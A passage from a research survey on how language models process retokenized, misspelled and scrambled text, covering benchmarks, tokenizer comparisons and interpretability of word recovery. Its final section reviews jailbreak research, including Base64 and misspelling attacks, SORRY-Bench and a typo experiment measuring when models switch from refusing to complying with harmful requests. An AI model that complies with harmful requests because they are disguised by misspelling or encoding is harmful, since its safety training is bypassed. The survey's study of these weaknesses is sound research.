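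depth(t) = (number of tokens in t) − (number of tokens in the canonical tokenization)

With the toy vocabulary, "garden" has 11 valid tokenizations. The canonical one has depth 0, "gard en" has depth 1, "ga rd en" and "gard e n" have depth 2, and the six single letters have depth 5. Ten such words in a row would have 11¹⁰ tokenizations, or about 26 billion.

One of the 11 is "ga r d en", at depth 3. It contains the same four tokens as the misspelling "ga d r en", in a different order. If a model behaves differently with "ga r d en" than with the single token "garden", the segmentation must be responsible, because the text is the same. Any further difference between "ga r d en" and "ga d r en" comes from the spelling.

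Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, make the same argument about typos in general. A typo can move token boundaries, remove clues to a word's identity or change the meaning, while retokenization only moves the boundaries. They gave OLMo-2 7B Instruct several altered versions of each programming problem and counted the problem as solved if any version led to a correct program. The model solved more problems when the prompts had typos than when they were retokenized, however many versions it received. Jain and colleagues infer that much of a typo's effect comes from the changed text itself. But the retokenized prompts also had more tokens than the misspelled ones, so they may simply have disturbed the model more.

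Most single splits do little harm to a model's predictions. Wolf and colleagues split one token at a time, at 526 positions across 20 sentences, and measured the probability that the base model OLMo-2 7B assigned to a fixed continuation. The median split made the continuation about 10 percent less probable, and the worst made it about 56 times less probable, but 39 percent of splits made it more probable. When they added splits one after another, up to 20 per sentence, the continuation became harder to predict in every sentence, but at very different rates. Differences between sentences accounted for 43 percent of the variation, and the rise common to all sentences accounted for 36 percent. The number of splits is therefore only a rough guide to how much a retokenization will affect a model.

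Models can often reassemble a word from unfamiliar pieces, and much of this ability seems to emerge late in training. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, which have had only pretraining, could not write sensible text after a prompt cut into single characters. Versions that had also gone through supervised fine-tuning could do so. In this stage, a model learns from example answers. Jain and colleagues found that the ability rose more gradually during OLMo 2's pretraining, then sharply during fine-tuning. These results are slightly awkward for the mismatched generalization hypothesis, in which the ability to understand unusual inputs comes from pretraining, because later training appears to supply a good part of that ability for retokenized text.

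### Dropped words and changed characters

Deleting words degrades different models in much the same way, but the effect of changing characters varies between models. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector, and 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They corrupted up to half of each input by deleting random words or replacing characters with random ones. For the embedding models, they measured how well the similarity of two sentence vectors still matched human ratings. For the language models, they measured how much the predicted next-token probabilities differed from those for the clean text.

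With one word in ten missing, the nine embedding models kept between 87 and 89 percent of their clean score. With one character in ten replaced, they kept between 51 and 63 percent. Tao and colleagues describe each model's decline with a curve:

score at noise rate ε / clean score = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

Here *k* is the rate of decline, and *A* is the share of the score that noise can remove. *A* was close to 1 for all nine models. Across those models, *k* ranged from 1.41 to 1.57 under word deletion and from 5.68 to 8.70 under character replacement.

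The language models showed the same pattern, but more weakly. The spread between models, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 2.0 percent under word deletion and 4.8 percent under character replacement. In a subset of eight models, it was 4.9 percent when neighbouring letters were swapped and 5.5 percent for wrong-key typos.

Tao and colleagues trace the difference to tokenization. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged, while changing one character makes the tokenizer split the surrounding word again, and each tokenizer splits it differently. At a noise rate of 10 percent, one changed character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one deleted word altered 1.0 to 1.7. Their headline ratio is larger, at four to ten times, because it compares equal noise rates, and character noise affects more words than word deletion at the same rate. Replacing one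 character in ten changes about 41 percent of five-letter words, while deleting one word in ten affects only 10 percent.

The evidence for this explanation is better for embedding models than for language models. The spread under character noise was 14.2 percent across the embedding models, but 5.6 or 8.6 percent within groups that shared a tokenizer, although these models tend to share an architecture too. In a more direct test, the corrupted characters came in runs of 12 instead of singly, at the same overall rate. This halved the number of altered tokens, and the spread fell from 14.3 to 5.6 percent.

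Seven of the language models belong to the Qwen2.5 family and use the same tokenizer. With one character in ten replaced, their predictions shifted by 0.266 to 0.363 on a scale where 0 means no change, compared with 0.241 to 0.363 across all 18 models. Something other than the tokenizer must therefore account for most of the variation. Greater size did not reliably reduce the shift either, which was larger in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model than in the versions with 14 billion parameters or fewer. A shift in predictions is not necessarily an error, so these figures don't show that the larger model understood less.

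The number of altered tokens also does not measure how much the meaning changes. Deleting a word moved the sentence vector about three times as far as respelling one, even when both altered the token sequence equally. A respelled word still carries information about the original, unlike a deleted one.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

Comparing existing models can't isolate the tokenizer, because they also differ in training data and design. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models of about one billion parameters each, with the same architecture, starting values and data sources, and gave each a different existing tokenizer. They tested the models on easy multiple-choice completions, such as naming the capital of France, in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Native speakers wrote altered versions of each question. The score is the relative loss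 of accuracy:

loss = (accuracy on the original − accuracy on the altered version) / accuracy on the original

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Spelling and grammar errors, English | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 8% | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 259 | 4% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 8% | 16% | 19% | 24% |
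| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 7% | 14% | 21% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 11% | 15% | 24% | 26% |
| Aya | 255,029 | 14% | 19% | 25% | 26% |
| Mean of all 14 | – | 11% | 15% | 21% | 24% |

The table groups typos with look-alike characters, spacing errors and scanning errors as "noise", so it gives no separate figure for typos. The English questions are variations on only 40 originals, which makes gaps of a few points hard to interpret.

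A larger vocabulary did not protect a model. TokenMonster, which had the best average, has one of the smallest vocabularies and learned it from English text alone. Its algorithm looks ahead, revises where it splits the text, and limits how many ways the same word can be represented as tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this consistency explains the result, though the model was also less accurate on the unaltered questions.

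Altered formatting hurt performance far more than misspelling did. When the questions used decorative Unicode letters, such as circled letters, the average loss was 53 percent. The model with the XGLM tokenizer lost only 11 percent, because that tokenizer converts such characters to ordinary ones before splitting the text into tokens. This also means it can't represent the decorative forms.

The researchers conclude that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size. They trained models with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer at 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters, and the average losses were 26, 26 and 22 percent. But they name noise as the exception to this stability across sizes, so the tokenizer may matter less for typos as models grow.

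### Models that read bytes or characters

Some models have no learned vocabulary and read text one character or byte at a time. A byte-level model reads "garden" as six tokens and "gadren" as the same six with two swapped. One wrong letter therefore doesn't change the tokens for the rest of the word. But "jugde" and "jupte" both differ from "judge" in two positions, so the model still has to learn from data that "jugde" is closer.

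Tao and colleagues found the clearest gain from reading characters in a controlled comparison. They gave the same further training to CANINE, a character-level model, and three models with ordinary tokenizers. With one character in ten replaced, CANINE kept 70 percent of its score on clean text, while the others kept 49 to 55 percent. All four did about equally well when words were missing. *KOMBO* (2026) reports a similar contrast in Korean, where performance fell less steeply with typos for models that read characters or parts of characters than for models that read larger units.

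*Beyond Clean Accuracy* tested PIXEL, which reads text as an image and so can use the shapes of letters. At a typo rate of 40 percent, PIXEL lost 3.5 percent of its accuracy at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, while BERT lost 20.4 percent.

Reading bytes is no guarantee of robustness, however. ByT5's loss on English noise in the table above is only one point better than the mean. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, converted Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B into models that read and write bytes, then tested them on sentence completions with five kinds of distortion, including dropped characters, repeated characters and random capitals. Their robustness score is the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that survives:

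robustness = 100 × (accuracy on distorted text − 25) / (accuracy on clean text − 25)

The 25 is the percentage expected from guessing among four options. Llama's score fell from 59.7 to 55.4 after conversion to bytes, and Qwen's fell from 68.3 to 53.4. The converted models group bytes into larger chunks before processing them, and they had learned to end a chunk just before each space, so they split text with a space after every letter into single letters.

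An intermediate version of the converted Llama model, which read bytes but still wrote tokens, adapted better to letter-spaced text than the original did. Before training on distorted examples, the byte-reading model chose the right ending for 48.8 percent of the letter-spaced items and the original for 46.6 percent. After the training, the byte-reading model rose to 56.1 percent and the original stayed at 46.6. Across all five distortions, though, the two had nearly equal robustness scores both before the training (59.1 for the byte-reading model and 59.7 for the original) and after it (69.9 and 68.7). Training can thus provide much of the robustness people expect from bytes. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) likewise credits robustness against typos to training on text cut into pieces of several sizes.

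Byte-level models also need more symbols to represent the same text. ByT5 needs 4.4 tokens for an average English word, while the other 13 tokenizers in the comparison need between 1.1 and 1.8. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained byte-level and token-based models to write code, using the same number of symbols for each. A token held 3.7 bytes on average, so the byte-level model saw about a quarter as much code. At seven billion parameters, the byte-level model solved 26.2 percent of the test problems at the first attempt, compared with 32.9 percent for the token-based model.

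The order reversed when Zheng and colleagues rewrote each problem in several ways and counted it as solved only if the model succeeded on every version. The byte-level model then solved 18.7 percent of the problems and the token-based model 14.9 percent. The rewrites changed the code's layout, names, syntax and descriptions, and most of the byte-level model's advantage came from the layout changes, so the result is only weak evidence about misspelled words. A model that trained mostly on tokens but read bytes when used did well on both measures, scoring 32.9 and 19.1 percent.

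The benefits and drawbacks persist in a larger model. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a 27-billion-parameter model to bytes. The byte version was better at manipulating characters, especially Chinese ones, but its answers took two to four times as many symbols, and it lost some knowledge about Chinese characters. Neither version could reliably count positions in a Chinese text.

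Searches have found no study that measures whether byte-level models refuse harmful requests more consistently under spelling noise. The 14 models of Altıntaş and colleagues can't be used to test this, because they are base models without safety training. A model whose vocabulary consisted only of single bytes would be immune to retokenization, since every text would have exactly one valid tokenization. Misspelled requests would still be unusual input, and if the model's safety training covered only normal spelling, reading them more easily could make it less safe.

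## How language models recover a distorted word

A model that understands "gadren" has to rebuild the word from tokens that may never have stood for it before. By 2023 the best model could do this with text that most people can't read. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, gave language models 418 sentences from that year's news, which the models were unlikely to have memorised, and asked for the original wording. In the hardest condition the researchers shuffled every letter of every word, so one sentence began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs" instead of "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". They scored the answers by edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another:

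recovery rate = 1 − (distance from restored sentence to original) / (distance from scrambled sentence to original)

GPT-4's recovery rate was above 95 percent whether the scrambling left a word's first and last letters in place, only the first, or neither. Other leading models of the time came fairly close to GPT-4 when the first and last letters stayed in place, but did much worse when every letter could move.

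GPT-4 could also answer scrambled questions without being asked to restore the text first. On multiple-choice maths problems, shuffling all the letters in each word of the question lowered its accuracy only from 66.9 to 64.2 percent, while GPT-3.5 fell from 52.8 to 29.9 percent. In *Mind Scramble*, Yu, Mao and colleagues (2024) had eight models restore fully shuffled maths problems. GPT-4o scored 93.8 percent, GPT-4o mini 68.3, Llama 3.1 70B 39.5 and the small Gemma 2 2B 16.6. Frontier models have improved greatly since then, so the best ones probably read such text at least as well as GPT-4o did.

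Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4, and Cao and colleagues could only guess why it succeeded, perhaps because of its size or the many misspellings in its training data. Researchers have learned about the internal process from smaller open-weight models.

### Assembling a word from its pieces

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer updates one vector per token, called the token's *hidden state*, in two steps. Attention lets a token take in information only from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. When a word is split into several tokens, the last token's hidden state is therefore the first that can combine information from the whole word.

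Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for whole words at that position in Llama 2 7B. They took words that normally form one token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces such as "ca" and "ts" without changing the spelling. They then checked which entry in the model's vocabulary had the vector closest to the hidden state of the last piece. Around the middle of the model's 32 layers, the closest entry was the original word in more than 80 percent of cases. Recovery was much less reliable, at about 40 percent, when the researchers instead swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted a letter or added one. If a word counts as recovered when it appears in any layer, the figures rise to 93 percent for split words and 66 percent for misspelled ones.

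Attention gathers the pieces of a word in the early layers. The last token of a two-token word attended strongly to the first token in the first two or three layers, and this attention then dropped by up to 90 percent. The whole word appeared in the output of the feed-forward networks a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state, which suggests that these networks supply it.

To test this, Kaplan and colleagues split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted only the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, in about 5 percent of layers. Recovery of the whole word fell from 85 to 18 percent, while deleting the same number of outputs at random made little difference. The deletions also made the model worse at using the word. Llama 2 named the right capital for 95 percent of countries when their names were intact and 88 percent when they were split. Accuracy for split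 names fell to 74 percent when random outputs were deleted and to 41 percent when the deleted outputs carried the country's name.

The researchers concluded that the model has an inner lexicon larger than its tokenizer's vocabulary. As further evidence, they took words that the tokenizer always splits into several tokens, copied the hidden state of each word's last token into a new prompt, and asked the model to repeat the word. The model repeated 64 percent of the words correctly when the hidden states came from the best layer. It could not repeat about 23 percent of them from any layer, so the lexicon, if it exists, is incomplete.

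*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) separates the two steps more cleanly by comparing words that share a piece. Llama 2 7B rebuilds "poor" from "po" and "or", but largely fails to rebuild "error" from "err" and "or". The last piece is the same, so the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first. The researchers copied one early layer's attention output from the successful run into the failed one and let the model continue. Across 6,409 such pairs, this change moved the failed run 53 percent of the way to the successful run's word.

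They then reversed the design, using pairs like "folder" ("fo", "lder") and "food" ("fo", "od") that share the first piece. Copying the attention output now closed only 1 percent of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output of the same layer closed 53 percent. Attention therefore carries information about which piece came before, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece. The same two steps appeared in all twelve models they examined. Longer words need only a few more layers. Two-piece words were mostly assembled by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, counting from zero, with information passing through the middle pieces.

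How well the model assembles a split word depends on where the word is split. Llama 2 treats "ad" plus "vanced" almost exactly like "advanced" and predicts a word such as "technology" next. Given "advance" plus "d", it predicts endings like "raft", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word. In the fifth of split words with the best-assembled hidden states, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the worst fifth. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden states, could distinguish these two groups using hidden states from an early layer. Given one word from each group, it would rank them correctly about 94 percent of the time, though the test excluded the harder cases in between.

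Busigin and Pinter dispute the idea of a lexicon. When they scaled the feed-forward output up from zero to its normal strength, the match with the intact word improved smoothly, and they argue that looking up a stored entry would have produced a jump. This argument is weaker than it seems, because they scaled the output after the network had computed it. The match would have improved gradually even if the output were a stored entry. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors, so the two accounts may be more similar than their terms suggest. Neither has been fully tested on misspellings, since Busigin and Pinter used only correctly spelled words.

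### Word recovery from single characters

The extreme case of retokenization is text cut into single characters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, asked whether models read such text as characters or first turn it back into words. In each layer, they listed the five vocabulary entries closest to the hidden state of every character. The recovery score is the share of the text's normal tokens that appear somewhere in these lists:

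recovery score = (number of distinct normal tokens found in the lists) / (number of distinct normal tokens in the text)

On a set of easy science questions, the results were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, single characters | Highest recovery score in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

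All three models recovered many words, but the score does not reliably show which model handles distortion best, since Qwen had the lowest score and lost the least accuracy. Qwen scored only 39 percent on tokens of five or more characters, so it may represent longer words in a way this method misses. How early a model recovers words also matters, because Llama recovered most of its words only in later layers. Within a model family, larger models recovered more words early and lost less accuracy. Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.3 points at 7 billion.

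Two interventions suggest that models need the recovered words. In the first, Yang and colleagues took the hidden states of a word's characters and removed the component that pointed towards that word. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal started in the early layers but hardly at all when it started late, presumably because the model had already used the words by then. In Llama, only about a quarter of the words were recoverable in the early layers, yet removing them caused most of the drop in accuracy.

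The second intervention stopped the characters of a word from attending to one another. Blocking this attention in the first five layers lowered the recovery score in every model on every dataset, and blocking it from the early layers onward also sharply reduced accuracy. In one example, a model asked character by character for the capital of France gave "Paris" a probability of 99.98 percent. When attention was blocked only among the letters of "France", that probability dropped to 18 percent, followed by "Rome" at 17 percent and "Berlin" at 12 percent. The model still predicted capital cities but could no longer reliably identify the country.

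Some trace of the distortion remains after a model recovers a word. Jain and colleagues found that retokenizing a prompt or adding typos shifted the hidden state of its last token in OLMo-2 7B. During pretraining, both shifts shrank in every layer they plotted except the final one, where they grew. A model can therefore process two versions of a prompt similarly through most of its layers and still produce different outputs.

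### Scrambled words and the SemRecScore

*Word Form Matters* (2025) follows scrambled words through three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. Its measure, the semantic reconstruction score or *SemRecScore*, is the cosine similarity of two hidden states in the same layer:

SemRecScore = (o · s) / (‖o‖ ‖s‖)

Here *o* is the hidden state of the intact word, which is a single token, and *s* is the hidden state of the scrambled word's last token. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. To check the measure, the researchers compared the model's predictions after the intact word with its predictions after versions scrambled to different degrees. When two versions differed greatly in how scrambled they were, the one with the lower score almost always changed the predictions more.

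The experiment varied word form and context separately. The researchers shuffled a stretch covering none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a word's inner letters, so "relationship" with half shuffled became "relatinioshp". They also kept all, some or none of the other words in the sentence and replaced the rest with underscores. This gave 25 combinations, which they tested on 7,556 samples.

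Word form strongly affected how well the models recovered a word, while context had almost no effect. A scrambled word started out unrelated to the original and became more similar from layer to layer. By the final layer, the similarity score was close to 1 with a quarter of the inner letters shuffled, but only about 0.5 with all of them shuffled. Removing all the other words in the sentence barely changed these results, even for the most heavily scrambled words. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores of heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers. The researchers suggest that a large model stops matching such a word to the original and processes it as something unrelated.

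Context may have had little effect because every target word had at least ten letters, and long words seldom share their inner letters with another word; "relatinioshp" can hardly be anything but "relationship". A hidden state also contains no information about later words, so the score doesn't reflect any correction the model makes later in the sentence. The finding therefore applies to how Llama models encode long words, and is weaker evidence of how they would handle shorter ones, such as a scrambled "from" or "trial".

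Attention in each layer consists of several *heads* that work in parallel, and *Word Form Matters* identifies some that attend mainly to the pieces of the current word. In the smallest model, three heads in the last layer did this at every level of scrambling, and two in the first layer did it whenever a word was scrambled. Total attention to the word's own pieces rose with scrambling, but part of that rise may occur only because scrambling splits a word into more pieces and the total adds up attention over all of them. The researchers only observed these heads, so the models might recover the words without them.

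Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, switched off components of the models. They inserted a stray character into the most important word of a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked the models to name the word being defined, in this case "cygnet". They looked for neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks, that were more active for the misspelled definition than for the normal one. To exclude neurons that responded only to the unusual tokens, they also required more activity than for correctly spelled text split into the same number of tokens.

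Switching off the 0.5 percent of neurons that best met these conditions lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 86 to 73 percent on misspelled definitions and from 100 to 84 percent on normal ones. Switching off random neurons did little harm to either. So these "typo neurons" are important for reading in general and are not a separate spelling corrector. The effect was smaller in Gemma 2 27B, at about four points for both kinds of text.

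Many of these neurons are in the middle layers, which earlier research associates with combining information from the whole sentence. Tsuji and colleagues infer from this location that models use wider context to repair typos, contrary to *Word Form Matters*, but they did not test this by removing the context. The tasks also differ, because a model reading a definition can work out one misspelled word from the other words, and it only has to get the definition's overall meaning right.

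### Results across tasks

How much a distortion lowers accuracy depends on which letters move. The table shows how accurately five of the eight models that Yu and colleagues tested solved school maths problems.

| Model | Normal text | Word endings reordered | Word beginnings reordered | Inner letters shuffled | All letters shuffled | Words reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.8% | 91.5% | 89.3% | 89.8% | 82.7% | 68.3% |
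| GPT-4o mini | 90.3% | 86.0% | 82.0% | 79.2% | 45.0% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.0% | 94.5% | 93.5% | 88.0% | 51.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% | 76.0% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 15.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 59.3% | 40.3% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 6.5% | 1.3% |

Every model did worst on reversed words, even though reversal follows a simple rule and random shuffling does not. This may be because a random shuffle leaves some letters in or near their original places. Models that are about equally good at normal text can differ greatly on reversed text. Llama 3.1 70B solved more of the normal problems than GPT-4o, but only 3.6 percent of the reversed ones.

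Accuracy fell most on maths problems. Averaged over all the models and distortions, including reordered words and sentences, the models kept 68 percent of their normal accuracy on maths, 82 percent on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and 96 percent on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Yu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the logical complexity of the tasks, but guessing explains part of it. With reversed words, Llama 3.1 8B answered 66 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly but only 20.9 percent of the everyday questions, which is about chance for questions with five options. A high score on a test that is easy to guess is therefore weak evidence that a model has read the text.

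GPT-4o did as well or slightly better on the yes-or-no questions when the letters were out of order, scoring 91.3 percent on normal text and between 91.3 and 93.5 percent on the scrambled versions. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign that models rely on statistical cues instead of reading as people do, but differences of one or two points could also be chance.

### When two words become one

If a reader ignored the order of a word's inner letters, some words would become indistinguishable, such as "form" and "from" or "trial" and "trail". In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) call these *collapsing words* and count them in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of English. Only 1,372 of its nearly 1.1 million distinct strings, or about 0.12 percent, collapse with another. If the outer letters can move too, so that "listen" also collapses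 with "silent", the number rises to 13,904, or 1.27 percent.

The problem is larger in running text than these percentages suggest, because some collapsing words are very common. The 1,372 words occur an average of 1,828 times each, or about 2.5 million times in total, which is roughly one word in 40. By the same calculation, more than a third of the words in the corpus are ambiguous when all the letters may move, so keeping the first and last letters in place removes most of the ambiguity.

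When a scrambled word could be more than one real word, context usually shows which is meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid each such word in its sentence and checked which of the possible words BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words, ranked as more likely. BERT ranked the right word first 96.6 percent of the time when only inner letters could move and 97.0 percent when all could. It was nearly always right with "form" and "from", but only 39 percent of the time when the word was "spectre" and the alternative was "sceptre". The rest of the sentence was spelled normally, so the task was easier than reading a fully scrambled text. Context may also not explain all of BERT's accuracy, because always picking the more common word would often be right for a pair like "from" and "form".

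Sperduti and Moreo then trained three small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia. They trained the first on normal text, the second on text with each word's inner letters in alphabetical order ("embedding" became "ebddeimng"), and the third on text with all of each word's letters in alphabetical order. They tested the models on eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark.

| Training text | Average score after 0.5 million steps | After 2 million steps |
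|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.712 | – |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.709 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 |

With four times the training, the model that kept each word's outer letters in place nearly caught up with the normal model, while the model with fully sorted words did not improve. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that a model can learn to recover the information hidden by sorting the inner letters, but that sorting all the letters destroys some information. The comparison slightly favors the model that kept the outer letters, because the normal model did not get the extra training. Both sorted versions remained weak at judging whether sentences were grammatical.

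Sorting the inner letters always turns "embedding" into "ebddeimng", so a model can learn that string as a new word, much as it would learn a consistent spelling reform. None of these models learned to tolerate scrambling the way a person does. The experiment shows that English text stays informative when the order of each word's inner letters is lost, but it doesn't test whether a model trained on normal spelling recognises a scramble it has never seen.

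### Models compared with human readers

People and models both do worse as more letters move. People also do worse as letters move further from their original places, but the strongest models can handle much more scrambling than people can. GPT-4 restored sentences with fully shuffled letters, which people would have to work out like a puzzle, so its ability can't depend on letters staying close to their original places.

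**Letter identity.** Wrong letters generally slow people more than misplaced ones. Wrong letters that look like the originals slow people less, but a text-only model has no access to that resemblance. It is harder to say whether wrong letters also do more harm to models, because Kaplan and colleagues combined swaps, deletions and insertions in one condition, while Yu and colleagues shuffled the letters of whole words but added or deleted only about one letter, which naturally did less harm. A fair comparison would swap two letters in one condition and replace the same two in the other, as psychologists do when they turn "judge" into "jugde" and "jupte".

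The beginning of a word matters more than the end for both people and language models. In tests by Yu and colleagues, reordering the letters at the beginning lowered accuracy more than reordering those at the end in 21 of 24 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B also solved fewer of the maths problems when each word lacked its first letter (63.8 percent) than when it lacked its last (75.8 percent). In people, the first letter's advantage is partly visual. Models that read tokens don't see the word, so the effect in them must come from the tokenizer or from patterns in written language.

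Readers use the rest of the sentence to choose between candidate words, and they can look back when a word makes no sense. *Word Form Matters* concludes that people rely more on context as words become harder to recognise, while models keep relying on form. But the researchers measured only the models and took the findings about people from earlier publications. BERT's success with collapsing words shows that a model can use context when the form could be either of two words.

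Distorted spelling slows people down, by 11 to 36 percent for a single letter swap per word in an experiment by Rayner and colleagues. A language model does the same amount of computation for every token it reads, so misspelled words increase its computation mainly by breaking into more tokens. Shuffling the inner letters of words gave GPT-3.5 46.5 percent more tokens to read and lengthened its response time by 18 percent. A longer input would slow a model down even if the text were no harder for it to understand, though Yu and colleagues call the slowdown a human-like effect.

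Similar results can thus have quite different causes. Cao and colleagues, Yu and colleagues and *Word Form Matters* all draw parallels with human reading, but none of them tests psychologists' models of letter position, such as the overlap model, open bigrams, spatial coding or the noisy channel. Researchers could easily set up such a test by measuring whether a language model's hidden state for "judge" is closer to its hidden state for "jugde" than to the one for "jupte", and whether the overlap model's scores predict the size of the difference. They would need many words and several tokenizers, since a single swap can split one word into two tokens and another into five.

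The tokenizer is also the clearest difference between how language models and people read words. Llama 2 can misread "advanced" even when it is spelled correctly, because its tokenizer splits the word into "advance" and "d". A person reading the same word has no reason to make that mistake.

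## How often models refuse misspelled and scrambled requests

To find out whether distorted spelling weakens refusal, a tester has to send a model the same harmful requests in plain and distorted spelling and compare the answers. Few studies have compared requests that differ only in spelling. Most of these studies used small open-weight models, and they differ in their requests, judges and how often the models complied with plainly spelled requests. The figures below estimate the chance that a request sent once gets a harmful answer.

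### The first tests

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were among the leading chat models that spring. Their main set had 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 and half from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers from a model. Developers had used examples like these to inform safety training, so the models should have been well prepared to refuse them in plain spelling. Any on-topic answer counted as a success for the attacker, whatever its quality.

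Wei and colleagues considered leetspeak among other disguises, but their clearest example used Base64, a computer encoding that people can't read on sight. Attacks built on their two explanations, mismatched generalization and conflicting goals, succeeded on all 32 requests, but that result covers much more than changed spelling. With only 32 requests, one changed answer moves the rate by about three percentage points.

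The researchers tried their best attacks on a second set of 317 requests that GPT-4 had written. They had kept only requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused in plain form, so the unsafe response rate started at zero. Any change in a model's answers, whatever its cause, could then only make the model look less safe.

A year later, Xie and colleagues made misspelling part of a standard test, SORRY-Bench. The test has ten unsafe instructions for each of 44 topics and rewrites them in 20 ways. Six of these change the writing style, for example by using slang, technical terms or misspellings. To judge the responses, the researchers trained a small language model on human ratings, which agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time. They tested over 50 models and found that rewriting an instruction could notably change how often a model complied.

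The judge in SORRY-Bench marks a response as "fulfillment" if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request. Some of the benchmark's 44 topics, such as legal advice, are only potentially unsafe. Most models answer requests for legal advice, and those answers count as fulfillment. A fulfillment rate of 20 percent therefore doesn't mean that a model gives dangerous help one time in five.

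### Ordinary typos

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 40 percent of real user inputs contain typos or grammatical errors. The paper's own experiment is the most direct test of how such errors affect refusals.

The test used 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and 50 harmless ones from a collection of ordinary instructions. Three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B) received each request in plain spelling, with light typos and with heavy typos. The light version had about three slips per message, such as a wrong-key typo, a misplaced capital or a wrong punctuation mark. The heavy version had a wrong-key typo in every second word, which few people would produce by accident.

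Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared each answer to a misspelled request with the answer to the plain version. It judged whether the tested model had understood both requests the same way and whether the two answers were substantively the same, including the decision to refuse or comply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to rate one request about biosecurity, which left 49 harmful requests per model and 294 pairs of answers.

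| Model | Understood, light typos | Same answer, light typos | Understood, heavy typos | Same answer, heavy typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 82% | 98% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98% | 88% | 92% | 76% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96% | 86% | 86% | 63% |

Llama understood nearly all of the heavily misspelled harmful requests, but it answered fewer than two thirds of them the same way as it did without the typos. This would be expected if understanding and refusing were separate abilities. However, heavy typos also changed its answers to half of the harmless requests, so much of the change has nothing to do with refusal.

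The decision switched between refusing and complying in 27 of the 294 harmful pairs, or 9.2 percent. In 15 pairs the model complied with the misspelled request but refused the plain one, and in the other 12 it did the reverse, for a net change toward compliance of three answers, or one percentage point. If typos were equally likely to push a model in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would occur about 70 percent of the time. So the experiment gives no real evidence that typos make these models less safe on balance, though with only 27 switches it could easily have missed a modest effect.

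Heavy typos caused most of the switches. David and colleagues report that, with heavy typos, Llama switched toward compliance on 20 percent of requests, Gemma on 16 percent and Qwen3 on 8 percent. With 49 requests per model, those rates add up to about 22 switches, but only 15 switches in total went toward compliance, so the rates presumably include switches in both directions. On that reading, the decision switched in about 15 percent of pairs with heavy typos and 3 percent of pairs with light ones. Even if all 15 switches toward compliance occurred with heavy typos, they would make up 10 percent of those pairs.

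Some of these switches are also less alarming than the word "compliance" suggests. In the one example the paper prints, a request about breaking into a heavily guarded building, Llama refused the plain version outright. With heavy typos, it again said that it couldn't assist, but then described the building's security measures in general terms. David and colleagues present this as a failure of the model's safety training. A judge that searched for stock refusal phrases would probably have counted both answers as refusals.

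### Random wrong letters and unusual tokens

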